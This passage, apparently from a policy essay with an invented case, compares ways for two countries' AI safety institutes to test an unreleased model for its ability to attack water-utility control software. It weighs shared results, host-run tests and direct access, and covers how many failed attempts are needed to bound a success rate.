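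Sharing results is the design that needs the fewest resources and new rules. It also lets a government keep what it has already received if the other's policy changes. If Marenne's government banned foreign access to Kestrel on 12 May, Calder would immediately lose any live connection but keep the extract. The drawback is that Calder learns only the results of the tests Marenne chose to run.

Having the host run the test is closest to how securities regulators already work. Calder could send a copy of its old Sluicegate and a list of things to try, and two of its staff could watch by video, much as the SEC's lawyer sat in on the FCA's interview in the Brannock case. The Marenne institute would control Kestrel throughout and could leave dangerous details out of what it sends back.

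Calder would need to know how hard Marenne tried. If Kestrel fails all 50 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 6%, because at that rate 50 failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 500 straight failures, the same calculation gives about 0.6%. The agreement should therefore require the host to report the number of attempts, the tools the model had and the time it spent, not just whether it succeeded. Securities regulators need such a rule less, because the contents of a bank statement don't depend on how hard anyone looked for it.

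The host also has to run the tests, and if nine institutes each send three a month to the one country that has the model, its staff will have time for little else. The MMoU's provision for consulting about expensive requests and the FCA's practice of sharing costs would also work for model tests, though money is of limited use if the host has too few engineers.

*Safer together* warns that institutes could come to rely on each other too much, since a political shift or a diplomatic quarrel may end their cooperation. Both designs that leave the testing to Marenne have this weakness. A Calder institute that never handles an unreleased model may find it hard to judge Marenne's results, and even harder to take over the testing if Marenne stops helping. Direct access would give Calder's staff experience with unreleased models, but it would require the most new rules and the most trust from Orrin.

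For the eleven waterworks, having Marenne run the test seems best. It addresses Calder's question, can be finished before 1 June, and gives Calder no dangerous method. The case for direct access is stronger when Calder cannot show Marenne what it wants to test. If the old version of Sluicegate also ran a naval base's water supply, Calder would be unlikely to send the details abroad, and it would not want to type them into Kestrel on Orrin's servers. It would need a copy of the model on its own secure computers, the one kind of access that Orrin could neither log nor revoke.
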